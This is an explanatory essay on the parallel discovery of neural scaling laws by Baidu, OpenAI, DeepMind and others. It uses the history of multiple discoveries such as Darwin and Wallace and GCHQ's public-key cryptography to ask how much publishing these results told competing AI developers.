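# Parallel discoveries of neural scaling laws and what publishing them told competitors

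## What scaling laws are, and what their papers could tell a rival

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a neural network's error from its size, the amount of training data, or the computing power used to train it. Between 2017 and 2022, the Chinese search company Baidu, the American developer OpenAI, Google's London laboratory DeepMind and a few academics published such formulas, and developers of large language models now use them to plan training runs that cost tens of millions of dollars. Several of these groups found similar curves within a few years of one another, which raises the question of how much competitors with the staff and computers to fit the same curves learned from any single paper.

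A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its parameters, and their count, N, is the model's size. Training starts with random parameter values and changes them a little at a time to improve the outputs. A language model trains on text, which software first cuts into tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. D is the number of tokens the model trains on.

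Loss is the score that training tries to lower. To calculate it, researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token in text it did not train on, drop the minus signs, and average the results. A model that was certain and right every time would score 0. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 10%.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain the usual estimate in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*: C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described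 in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations.

### Power laws and straight lines

A power law is a relation of the form y = a × x^b, where b is called the exponent. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + b × log x, so a power law plotted on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope b. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Each doubling of x multiplies y by the same factor, whether x started at a million or a billion. A laboratory can therefore train a series of small, cheap networks, draw a line through their losses, and estimate how well a much larger network would perform before paying to train it.

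OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, with a fitted exponent of −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. With the paper's other constant filled in, the formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 2.19 for one of 3 billion. The typical probability on the right token rises from 10% to a little over 11%, a small gain for a model twice the size. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters, and enough data to match. For a model of 175 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 1.60, or a probability of 20%, if the trend holds that far and the data do not run short. Someone who trusts the formula can decide whether that improvement is worth the money before training the model.

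Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can bring the loss to zero, and many later papers add a floor to the power law: L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. In that version, only the loss above the floor makes a straight line on log-log axes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the power law as a local description whose slope may differ between experiments. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) likewise warns that the exponents do not have the status of physical constants. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) is more hopeful, and lists scaling laws with the laws of Kepler and Hooke as simple regularities that a theory can build on.

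Liu and Gore (2026) go furthest, arguing in *Neural Scaling Universality* that generic features of today's language models fix the exponents, while the coefficients (the a in y = a × x^b) vary with the data and the design. If they are right, a rival can use another laboratory's published exponents, whereas if the sceptics are right it has to measure its own. A careful rival would probably run its own experiments either way, because in Liu and Gore's account the coefficients determine how best to divide a compute budget.

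### Four things a competitor could learn

The statement "the paper revealed the scaling laws" conflates four pieces of information that a rival might lack separately: predictability, the exponents, the allocation and commitment.

Predictability is the fact that error falls smoothly and foreseeably as scale grows. It is simple enough that a researcher could learn it at a conference. The basic idea was also old. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), a survey of 51 scaling papers, traces it to a 2001 study in which Banko and Brill saw error on a small language task fall as a power law in the amount of data. It took longer to establish that the pattern held for large neural networks, on many tasks, over a range wide enough to rely on.

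The exponents measure how fast a model's error, or loss, falls as scale increases. A rival who knows only that bigger is better can't estimate how much a given increase would help. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for compute, about 0.050, implies that ten times the compute should cut the loss by about 11%, provided the developer uses it well.

The best allocation is the split of a fixed compute budget between parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss. Since C is roughly 6ND, a developer who doubles the model without adding compute must halve the text it reads. Kaplan and colleagues' fit implied that a tenfold budget should go mostly into size, with about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of 2022 implied something close to 3.2 times each. By that later measurement, a rival who followed the 2020 recommendation exactly would have wasted part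 of its compute. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that DeepMind's allocation reduces the compute needed to match GPT-3 by roughly a factor of three, so publishing it could help a competitor a great deal.

Commitment is the news that a serious laboratory believes the result enough to spend money on it. Any developer with enough computers can measure predictability, the exponents and the allocation, because they are facts about neural networks, but a rival can learn what OpenAI's managers believe only from what OpenAI does. A paper full of fitted curves is a modest sign of that belief, since drawing the curves costs far less than acting on them. GPT-3 was a much stronger sign. Rethink Priorities estimates that GPT-3's compute cost about $12 million for the final training run and $49 million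 with the preliminary experiments, with a range of $15 million to $130 million for the second figure.

GPT-3 also produced a demonstration effect, in which a rival changes course after seeing a working system rather than after reading a formula. The two influences are hard to separate afterward, because GPT-3 showed both that OpenAI was willing to pay and that the result was good.

Some evidence suggests that competitors lacked belief in scaling more than they lacked resources. Rethink Priorities judged that Google's laboratories and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers for a model like GPT-3, but lacked the insight that such models would be useful and that the gains from scale were so predictable. Baidu had published a version of the finding about predictability more than two years before GPT-3, so the people who set budgets can fail to absorb a published result. GPT-3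 did not convince them at once either. *Are we in an AI overhang*, a forum post written in response to GPT-3, predicted that Google, Facebook and others would start projects a hundred times larger within months. Nine months later its author called the post "pretty 'shrill'" and wrote that people with such budgets had been much harder to convince than expected.

### The order of events, and the argument about them

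The main publications came in this order:

- December 2017: Baidu, on error and the amount of training data
- September 2019: Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, on model size and data together
- January 2020: OpenAI, on language models
- May 2020: OpenAI, on GPT-3
- March 2022: DeepMind, on Chinchilla

People draw opposite lessons from this list. Some say somebody would have found the result anyway, because computing was getting cheaper, models were already growing, and training the same network at many sizes and plotting the results takes patience rather than a deep idea. Parallel discovery, in which two or more groups reach the same result, seems to support this, at least where the groups worked separately and could have acted on what they found. Others answer that a paper can still change when a rival learns the result, or how confident the rival is in it, and that both may matter in a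 race.

These positions conflict less than they appear to, because the first holds only that someone would have found scaling laws eventually, while the second is almost entirely about when. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, a piece of fiction about a world without OpenAI or DeepMind, imagines companies still noticing that scaling works, but years later. Its author says the story is not evidence. The dispute is over the counterfactual effect of publication, meaning how much earlier a rival knew or acted because a paper appeared. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI's two papers of 2020 had stayed private, about six months would have passed before anyone else found either the scaling laws or a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90% range of one to eighteen months. This is one analyst's judgement and the range is wide, but it agrees with the first side that discovery was coming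 and with the second that the papers brought it forward.

Hindsight makes the first side's case look stronger than it should. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, an essay written for GPT-3's second anniversary, recalls that researchers first dismissed the model as a colossal waste, within half a year were explaining that they had predicted it all along, and by 2022 found the result "boringly obvious". The essay comes from a committed advocate of scaling, who may have exaggerated the reversal. Even so, people's claims after 2020 that scaling had been obvious are weak evidence of what they would have done without the papers. Experiments, plans and budgets from before May 2020 are better evidence.

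The competitors here are the developers able to train the largest models of their time, and in 2020 there were few. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that, in the two years after GPT-3, every publicly known model like it came from a company focused on machine learning with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one. *Who is leading in AI* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) found that Google, OpenAI and Meta had carried out some of the largest training runs. The group changes because older models become cheaper to reproduce while the largest models keep getting larger. Rethink Priorities estimated that Meta's 2022 imitation of GPT-3 cost about $6 million in total compute, roughly an eighth as much as the original. Yet Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers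 MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, notes that the experiments behind a scaling law are so costly that most of the research community cannot run them systematically. A university group or small company that cannot pay for dozens of training runs can get the exponents only from published papers, so such readers certainly learned a great deal from them. It is harder to say how much Google learned, because it could have paid for the runs.

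## When a parallel discovery shows that a paper told rivals little

People who doubt that a paper mattered often point out that somebody else found the same thing. They are arguing from a fact about the past, that two groups reached a result, to a claim about a world that never existed, in which the first group kept quiet and its competitors did much the same as they did in ours. The argument works only if five things are true:

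- The groups found the same thing, down to the details that a rival would use.
- Neither group learned it from the other, and they did not both get it from a common source.
- The rival in question had the result or was about to have it. It is not enough that somebody did.
- That rival believed the result strongly enough to act on it.
- The delay without the paper would have been short.

Sociologists call parallel discoveries "multiples" and have collected examples for over a century. Their work bears mostly on the first two conditions. They wanted to know how science as a whole advances, so they had little reason to ask who the second discoverer was, which matters a great deal to a laboratory deciding whether to publish.

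### Counting multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever invents it.

The American sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper that drew on 264 cases, hypothesizing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his thought). On this view, a discovery has only one discoverer, making it a singleton, because the other people working on it heard the news and stopped. One of Merton's examples was the English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish, whose unpublished findings others later rediscovered. According to the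 historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton also took scientists' concern for priority as a sign that somebody else is usually close behind. That is weaker evidence than Cavendish's case, since scientists can overestimate the competition.

A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot by itself show that discoveries are inevitable. Suppose many people each have a small, independent chance of hitting on an idea. The number of finders then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of ideas with exactly k finders is m^k × e^−m / k!, where m is the average number of finders per idea. If m is 1, about 37% of ideas get no finder, 37% get one, 18% get two and 8% get three or more. Someone who counted only the ideas that were found would see that about two in five had more than one finder, and might well call discovery inevitable, even though more than a third of the ideas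 were never found.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested this model on the older lists. In a 1978 study, which he summarizes in *Abstracts 1-199*, the Poisson distribution accounted for almost all the variation in the counts of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas, and it implied a large proportion of total failures. A 1979 study of 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors compared chance, genius and the spirit of the times as explanations. Chance did best, and the spirit of the times came second.

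In *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025), Li, Lin and Wu dispute the Poisson fit. They compared four collections: Merton's cases, a set of 1,434 that they credit to Simonton (whose own 1979 summary gives 579), 880 from an archive of protein structures, and 624 that they drew from citation records. All four had a long tail, with more discoveries by many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts. They conclude that Merton's mathematics was wrong but that he was right about inevitability. The long tail does not establish inevitability, because the same pattern would appear if a few ideas attracted many researchers while most attracted one or none.

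Estimating how often parallel discovery happens requires a sample of all discoveries, not just those known to have been made more than once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers several estimates. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, of whom 1.2% said that somebody had already anticipated their current project. Clancy doubles this to about 2.5%, since the average project was presumably half finished. The economists Hill and Stein found that 2.9% of protein structures had been worked out independently by more than one team. Patent disputes over who invented first affected at most 0.02% of applications. Clancy calculates that at such rates, decades could easily pass before someone else found a randomly chosen idea.

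Parallel discovery is more common for ideas that people expect to be important. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from what scientists knew before starting work, and found that the more promising proteins drew many more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy concludes that big, foreseeable discoveries have plenty of backup discoverers, and that the fragile discoveries are those whose importance nobody sees in advance.

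It is hard to say which kind of discovery scaling laws were. Anyone who already thought that very large language models would be valuable would naturally have looked for them. But Rethink Priorities judged that Google's laboratories and DeepMind lacked that insight before GPT-3. If so, fewer people were looking than one would now expect, given the value of the result.

*Idea Twins*, by the strategy professor Michaël Bikard, proposes using parallel discoveries as a research tool and describes an automatic method for listing recent ones. As Clancy explains it, the method looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parentheses, on the theory that those authors see both as sources for one idea. It found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, and many of the pairs had appeared back to back in one journal issue. Researchers can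 then compare idea twins much as they compare human twins. If two papers contain the same idea and only one became famous, something other than the idea must explain the difference.

Twin discoveries would be an excellent way to measure the effect of publication if one discoverer published and the other kept quiet. Bikard's method can't find such pairs because it detects only published papers that people cited, so it would miss a company's unpublished plots.

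### Whether it was the same thing

Bikard writes in INSEAD Knowledge that critics harshly criticized Ogburn and Thomas for being imprecise about what counts as a twin discovery. The objection applies to much of the literature. People often call findings "the same discovery" only years later, once it's clear which parts of the earlier work mattered.

Augustine Brannigan argues in *The Reification of Mendel* that Gregor Mendel's 1866 paper on peas was about whether crossing plants could produce new species. The paper is usually said to have set out the laws of heredity, which other botanists rediscovered in 1900. In Brannigan's account, scientists quarrelling over variation later reinterpreted the experiments in terms of their own work on natural selection. If Brannigan is right, a rival who read the paper in 1866 would not have found in it what geneticists find now.

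Citation data don't solve the problem. Li, Lin and Wu treat two papers as versions of one breakthrough if both displaced the same earlier paper. They measure displacement with the disruption index, D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk). Ni is the number of later papers that cite the new paper and none of its references, Nj is the number that cite both, and Nk is the number that cite only the references. If 70 papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 120 cite only the references, D is 60/200, or 0.3, which is above their cut-off of 0.2.

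Papers that scored high on the disruption index shared a subject label with the paper they displaced 62% of the time, against 1.5% by chance. This doesn't establish that the two papers deal with the same problem, because the labels cover fields as broad as molecular biology. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) also reports that a single missing citation can swing the index from −1 to 1, and that when one of two simultaneous papers cites the other, the index can hide the simultaneous discovery completely.

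When comparing what two laboratories knew about scaling laws, the details are likely to be the hard part, since a laboratory can know that error falls predictably with scale without knowing the best way to split compute between parameters and tokens. Someone who says years later that both laboratories "had scaling laws" may be crediting one of them with knowledge it lacked.

### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

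Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are probably the most famous twins, and Bikard cites them as two people who reached natural selection while working on different continents. But both had read the same book, in which Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outrun the food supply. Darwin read it in 1838, saw that animals and plants with useful variations would be more likely to survive the resulting struggle and leave offspring, and wrote out the theory at length in 1844 without publishing it. Wallace had read it years before he reached the same conclusion in 1858, during a fever in the Malay Archipelago. He posted the theory to Darwin, whose friends presented both men's work to the Linnean Society in London that July.

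Darwin and Wallace started from the same premise, which made them more likely to reach the same conclusion. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence that natural selection was bound to be discovered than it would be if they had started from different premises.

Still, a common source weakens the argument less than copying would. If Wallace had taken the idea from Darwin's manuscript, his discovery would be no evidence of what would have happened without Darwin. But Wallace did not need Darwin, and a paper by Darwin in 1858 could have taught him very little about the mechanism. The shared source does limit the conclusion to people who had read Malthus and could see how to use him. Malthus's book had been on sale since 1798, and a great many people had read it without seeing this use for it.

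Li, Lin and Wu present Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's 1953 paper as a proposal of DNA's double helix independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results, without her knowledge, before they finished their model. The two papers came out in the same issue of *Nature*, and a table of citations would not show that Watson and Crick had seen her results.

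Some borrowing is also unconscious. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) quotes Sigmund Freud on the "hidden and long-forgotten sources" of ideas that seem original to the people who have them. A machine-learning researcher can hear a result at a conference, or from a colleague who has just changed employers, and a year later believe that the team thought of it independently.

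### What GCHQ knew, and what it did about it

Public-key cryptography lets people who have never met send each other secret messages. Each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea first. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible, Clifford Cocks found a workable method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997. In the United States, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976, together with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a method much like Cocks's, which became famous as RSA.

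The first two conditions hold here about as well as they ever do, because the groups worked apart and found nearly the same thing, although Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, while the GCHQ reports were about secrecy. Yet the American papers told the world a lot. GCHQ knew the method and had told its American counterpart, but banks, software companies and university mathematicians did not know it and had no way of finding out.

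Arguments from parallel discovery often overlook the difference between someone else making a discovery and a particular rival knowing about it. Merton says of multiple discoveries that if one scientist had not made the discovery, another would have, and "another" can be anyone. The distinction can matter for decades. Clancy retells how Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had asked everyone in America likely to know about a problem that had resisted solution for 20 years. When the Iron Curtain fell, it turned out that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. If a university group fitted scaling curves at the same time as OpenAI, that is no evidence about what Google's managers knew.

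GCHQ also shows how the fourth condition can fail. It had the method but made little use of it because the arithmetic was slow on the machines of the time. The American papers contained little mathematics that was new to GCHQ, but they showed that capable outsiders thought the approach worth pursuing.

Merton offers a general reason why people may not act on a known result. Scientists often publish a finding that nobody takes up until someone else finds it again. Merton argues that later discoveries may be redundant but are not superfluous, because each one makes others more likely to notice the result and helps confirm it (though people have also made the same mistake independently). The idea that discoveries come in multiples is itself an example. By Merton's account, writers from Macaulay to Engels had noticed the pattern, but forty years after Ogburn and Thomas published their list of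 multiples, hardly anyone had built on it.

A paper may have the most influence on readers who already have its result. A team that has privately measured the same curve can recognize the match at once. If that team has spent a year failing to persuade its managers to pay for a bigger model, it can now show them a competitor's paper. The paper may change what the company does, even though it teaches the team nothing about neural networks.

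### How long the wait would have been

Usually nobody can observe what rivals would have done without a paper. The two historical pairs are partial exceptions, because in each the first discoverer kept quiet. About three years separated each of GCHQ's methods from its American counterpart, and nearly seven separated Ellis's idea from Diffie and Hellman's. Wallace's theory came 14 years after Darwin's unpublished essay. These pairs are famous because a second discoverer turned up, so the usual wait is probably longer.

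Whether three years is short depends on the field. Three years after OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020, its chatbot ChatGPT had been public for about two months, and other large technology companies were trying to match it. Even the six months that Rethink Priorities estimates could matter in that competition.

Merton is careful about the word "inevitable" because historians know who succeeded but usually not how many others tried and failed. They therefore can't say how many competent people it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time. If funders cut the number of groups working on a problem, a discovery that looked inevitable may stop being so, at least for a while. The same caution applies to AI, where only a few companies could afford the largest experiments in 2020.

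Rivals who can't read each other's work may also drift toward different questions. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of scientists during the First World War. The share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85% from its prewar level, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike each year. The effect of secrecy on patents was smaller. When the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months, rather than when it granted the patent, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by only 5% to 15%. So most of the overlap did not come from inventors being unable to see each other's applications. Large AI developers in 2020 were probably more like the patent applicants than the wartime scientists, because they hired from the same universities and read one another's papers on everything else.

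### Two biases in the record

The first bias is that organizations rarely report their private discoveries. GCHQ took 24 years to reveal Cocks's method, and a company that has found a cheaper way to train models has no obvious reason to disclose it. Publication also hides parallel discoveries that were under way, because other teams hear the news and drop the project. Simonton suspected that there are many more multiples than are recorded, particularly multiples with few finders. Papers therefore look more informative than they were, because the record omits rivals who already knew.

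The second bias works in the opposite direction. Once a result is famous, a claim to have known it already is easy to make and hard to disprove. Merton's rule of thumb was that if a biographer says a scientist cared little about priority, the scientist will probably be fighting over it a few pages later. One biographer called the surgeon William Halsted indifferent to priority, but the same book includes a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated all of a rival's work "by about six years (or five)".

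People can be sincere about what they discovered themselves and still be unreliable. In 1909 Freud told an American audience that Josef Breuer deserved the credit for creating psychoanalysis. By 1914, after friends had suggested that this was too generous, he had concluded, "I must be the true originator". Freud had been there throughout and could consult the published papers. An engineer trying to remember in 2023 what the team believed about scaling in 2019 is in a worse position.

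Some late claims of independent discovery are true, including GCHQ's claim that it had discovered public-key cryptography before others published it. But accepting every late claim would imply that nobody ever learned anything from a paper. These claims can be tested by looking for evidence that people created before they had any reason to want it.

The obvious evidence of a parallel discovery is a dated document. Darwin could point to a letter of September 1857 to the American botanist Asa Gray that outlined his theory of natural selection, and GCHQ had internal reports on public-key cryptography. Structural biologists normally deposit a finished protein structure in the Protein Data Bank before the paper appears, usually in confidence, so Hill and Stein could tell when two teams had solved the same protein separately. AI developers have no such archive, but they do have dated memos, plots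 and budget requests. These can show what somebody in the company knew, but a plot in one researcher's folder is poor evidence of what the people in charge of the budget believed.

A model already in training is better evidence that a developer knew a scaling law before a rival published it, because it also suggests that the developer believed the law. Suppose a developer began an expensive training run before a rival's paper came out, using roughly the numbers of parameters and tokens that the paper later recommended. One such match could be luck, but several in a row would be hard to explain unless the developer already had the formula and trusted it.

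Acknowledgements in papers mostly help show whether two groups worked independently. If the authors thank someone at a rival laboratory, the groups were in contact, although the absence of thanks proves little. Statements are most believable when they do the writer no credit. Researchers have little to gain by falsely writing that they changed course after reading a competitor's result, but they can gain credit by falsely writing that they already knew it.

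## Baidu, 2017: error falls as a power law in data

In December 2017, nine researchers at Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017), with measurements showing that a neural network's error falls along a predictable curve as its training data grow. The work had a commercial purpose. Baidu could improve its products by designing better networks, but that depended on what the researchers called "unreliable epiphany". Collecting more data and buying more computers was less risky if the gain could be estimated beforehand.

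### How they measured it

The team studied four tasks: translating German into English, predicting the next word or character of English text, labelling photographs, and turning speech into text. For each task they took a large training set and one or more network designs that had recently set records. They shuffled the training set and cut it into shards, each about twice as big as the last (0.1% of the data, then 0.2%, then 0.4%), until the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. They tested all the networks for a task on the same examples, none of which appeared in the shards.

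The team searched for the best network for each shard, because a network that is too small for its data stops improving, and using the same network on every shard would have given a misleading curve. On the smallest shard they trained many versions with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest error. They then guessed how much bigger the network should be for the next shard, trained a random selection of candidates around that guess, and again kept the best. In most cases they also varied the training settings, such as how much the network changes at each step. The work took about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that do most neural-network training), and the longest runs lasted six weeks.

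Searching for the best network at each dataset size changed the fitted exponent substantially. Two fixed translation networks, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, had exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, but each was approaching an error floor that more data would not lower. The curve through the best network at each size had an exponent of only −0.128, and it followed a power law over a wider range of dataset sizes.

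### What they found

On every task, error fell as a power law in the amount of data. The last two columns here follow arithmetically from the exponents.

| Task and error measure | Exponent | Fall in error when data double | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, share of tokens wrong | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225 times |
| Language, loss per word | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000 times |
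| Language, loss per character | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600 times |
| Images, share of labels wrong | −0.309 | 19% | 9 times |
| Speech, share of characters wrong | −0.299 | 19% | 10 times |

Theorists had mostly predicted exponents of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data would halve the error. Error in real networks fell much more slowly than that, and it fell slowest in language models.

The rows are not quite comparable, because the exponent depends on how one counts errors. When Hestness and colleagues counted an image as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses, the exponent for the same task steepened from −0.309 to −0.488. The language losses also include a minimum set by the unpredictability of English, so the avoidable part of the loss was probably shrinking faster than the exponent of −0.066 suggests.

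The best network grew more slowly than the data did. For word models, the best number of parameters rose as roughly the 0.7 power of the number of words, so ten times the data called for a network about five times as large. The power was 0.57 for images and between 0.78 and 0.92 for character models, depending on the training procedure. (OpenAI's 2020 fit had the opposite tilt, with data growing more slowly than the model.)

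Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve into three regions. In the small-data region, the network has seen too few examples to do better than guess. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 categories, their image networks picked the wrong category about 99.9% of the time. In the power-law region, error falls predictably as examples are added. In the irreducible region, error stops falling because of mislabelled examples and randomness in the task. They reached this last region only on toy problems, so they had no evidence about how far the power law would continue on real ones.

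Better designs lowered the curve without making it steeper. The team compared two kinds of recurrent network, which read text one word at a time and keep a memory of what came before. The LSTM and a network with a considerably different internal structure had nearly identical exponents. Doubling the LSTM's depth from two layers to four made it about 1.5% worse at every size. Changing the training procedure for character models moved the whole curve by about 5%. If this held generally, a company could compare designs on a small dataset and expect the best one to stay ahead as the data grew.

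The evidence is weakest at the upper end of the curves. Word models began to drift above the line at 10% of the dataset and character models at 2%. The team took this as a sign that their training settings were wrong for larger networks, and further tuning closed most of the gap. That reading was reasonable, and later work supports it, but a sceptic in 2017 could have objected that tuning a model until its result lands near the line is weak evidence that the line continues.

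### The missing law in compute

The paper gives no formula linking error to training compute, which is what a developer with a fixed budget most wants to know, but a reader could have worked out a rough one. If the size of the best word model grows as the 0.7 power of the data, and every model trains on its data for the same number of passes, then compute grows as the 1.7 power of the data. Since loss scales as data to the power −0.066, it scales as compute to the power −0.066/1.7, or about −0.04. The same calculation for character models gives about −0.05. OpenAI measured the exponent directly in 2020 and got −0.050. The agreement is partly luck, since the two groups used different networks and units of text, but it suggests that Baidu could have concluded more about compute from its results than it did.

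Three of the researchers soon came closer. Ardalani, Hestness and Diamos, in *Have a Larger Cake and Eat it Faster Too*, a three-page paper from 2018, counted how many training steps a network needs to get within 1% of its lowest loss. They found that larger networks need fewer steps, and fitted the relation as

steps ≈ a × D^k₁ / M^k₂ + b

where D is the amount of data, M is the size of the model, and the other symbols are constants that differ between tasks. The work in each step grows in proportion to M. Leaving out b, total work therefore grows as D^k₁ × M^(1−k₂), and if k₂ is close to 1 a larger network costs no more to train than a smaller one. In September 2018 Hestness (2018), in *Your deep learning applications want scale (and how you can support them)*, a talk at an industry conference in San Francisco, reported that training time did stay roughly constant as models grew.

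Kaplan and colleagues also found that larger models need fewer training steps. Baidu's publications gave competitors no reason to stop training early, because the Baidu team had asked how long a network takes to finish learning. Kaplan and colleagues instead looked for the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, and found that a developer should train a larger model and stop while its loss is still about 10% above where it would end up.

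The 2017 paper also includes no Transformers, the design used in GPT-3 and its successors, which Google researchers had introduced only six months earlier. The team's largest network was a speech model with 193 million parameters, about 1/900 the size of GPT-3.

### The 2019 projection

In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) asked experts what error rates would be worth reaching, then used the power laws to calculate the data and parameters required. Datasets would have to grow by between 33 and 971 times and models by between 6.6 and 456 times. For word models, the target was to cut the loss per word from 3.37 to 2.48, near the lower limit that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated for English. Reaching that target would take 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. The character model would need 146 billion parameters, not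 far below GPT-3's count the following year.

They then estimated that, on a single chip comparable to the best of the day, one pass through the data would take about three months for speech or images, 84 years for the word model and 9,600 years for the character model. They worked out in detail how to speed up the word model. A more efficient version, spread over 2,048 chips, would finish one pass in 7.2 days. This relied on faster links between chips than were then usual, and on processing more examples at once than anyone had shown to work for such a model.

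The plan was large but not unrealistic, at about 354,000 chip-hours per pass. At roughly $3 an hour, a typical cloud price at the time, one pass would have cost about $1 million. The original, less economical word model would have needed about 3 × 10²² operations per pass, about a tenth of what GPT-3 used. Hestness and colleagues presented the result as a problem for chip designers and recommended more memory and larger on-chip caches to suit recurrent networks. That advice quickly became outdated because the largest language models were soon all Transformers.

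### Earlier curves

By 2017, the idea of extrapolating a learning curve to decide what to train was already 24 years old. In 1993 *Learning Curves*, by Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, described a method developed at AT&T's Bell Laboratories for choosing between classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Training every candidate on all the data would have taken too much computation. The method assumes that error on new examples falls towards a floor as a + b/l^α, where l is the number of training examples, and that error on the training examples rises towards the same floor as a − b/l^α. The sum of the two errors is the constant 2a and their difference is 2b/l^α, so both plot as straight lines against l on logarithmic axes. A few runs on small training sets are enough to draw the lines and read off a, b and α.

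They tried this on a network for reading handwritten digits. From three measurements, on up to 12,000 digits, they predicted that at 60,000 digits the new network would make less than half as many errors as the old one. This let them justify three weeks of training, and the measured error was close to the prediction. OpenAI used a scaling law the same way in 2020, but this earlier problem was very small, and they had no rule for how the network should grow.

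Hestness and colleagues do not cite the Bell Labs paper. Their work looks like a parallel discovery from a shared starting point, because both papers cite a 1992 work by Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, who used the physics of large systems to derive how learning curves should fall. Both groups took the power law from theory and added the measurement.

The Baidu team cited Banko and Brill's *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001). Banko and Brill, then at Microsoft Research, trained five simple programs to choose between words that people confuse, such as "to", "too" and "two", on up to a billion words. Earlier work on the task had used less than a million. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, they reported that the worst program, given about 20 million words, beat the best program given one million. They urged their field to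 put more effort into larger datasets and less into new methods.

Banko and Brill described their curves as "log-linear", meaning that accuracy rose by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in data. Sixteen years later, Hestness and colleagues read those curves as a power law in error. Google's 2017 study of image data likewise described a logarithmic gain, and the Baidu team called its conclusion curious. Logarithmic and power-law curves look much alike over a limited range but give different forecasts further out, so a reader of these earlier papers could have learned that more data helps without learning how much.

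The older work also conflicts with Baidu's finding that better designs don't change the slope. The simplest of Banko and Brill's programs was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion. Cortes and colleagues warned of similar reversals, giving an example in which the classifier that looks best at 10,000 examples is an inferior choice beyond 15,000. Curves that cross like this usually have different slopes or different floors, whereas Baidu found one slope per task. This is probably because Banko and Brill compared unrelated methods, while Baidu compared neural networks that resembled each other. If so, Baidu's finding was reliable only for the designs it had tried, and rivals could not tell from it how Transformers would scale.

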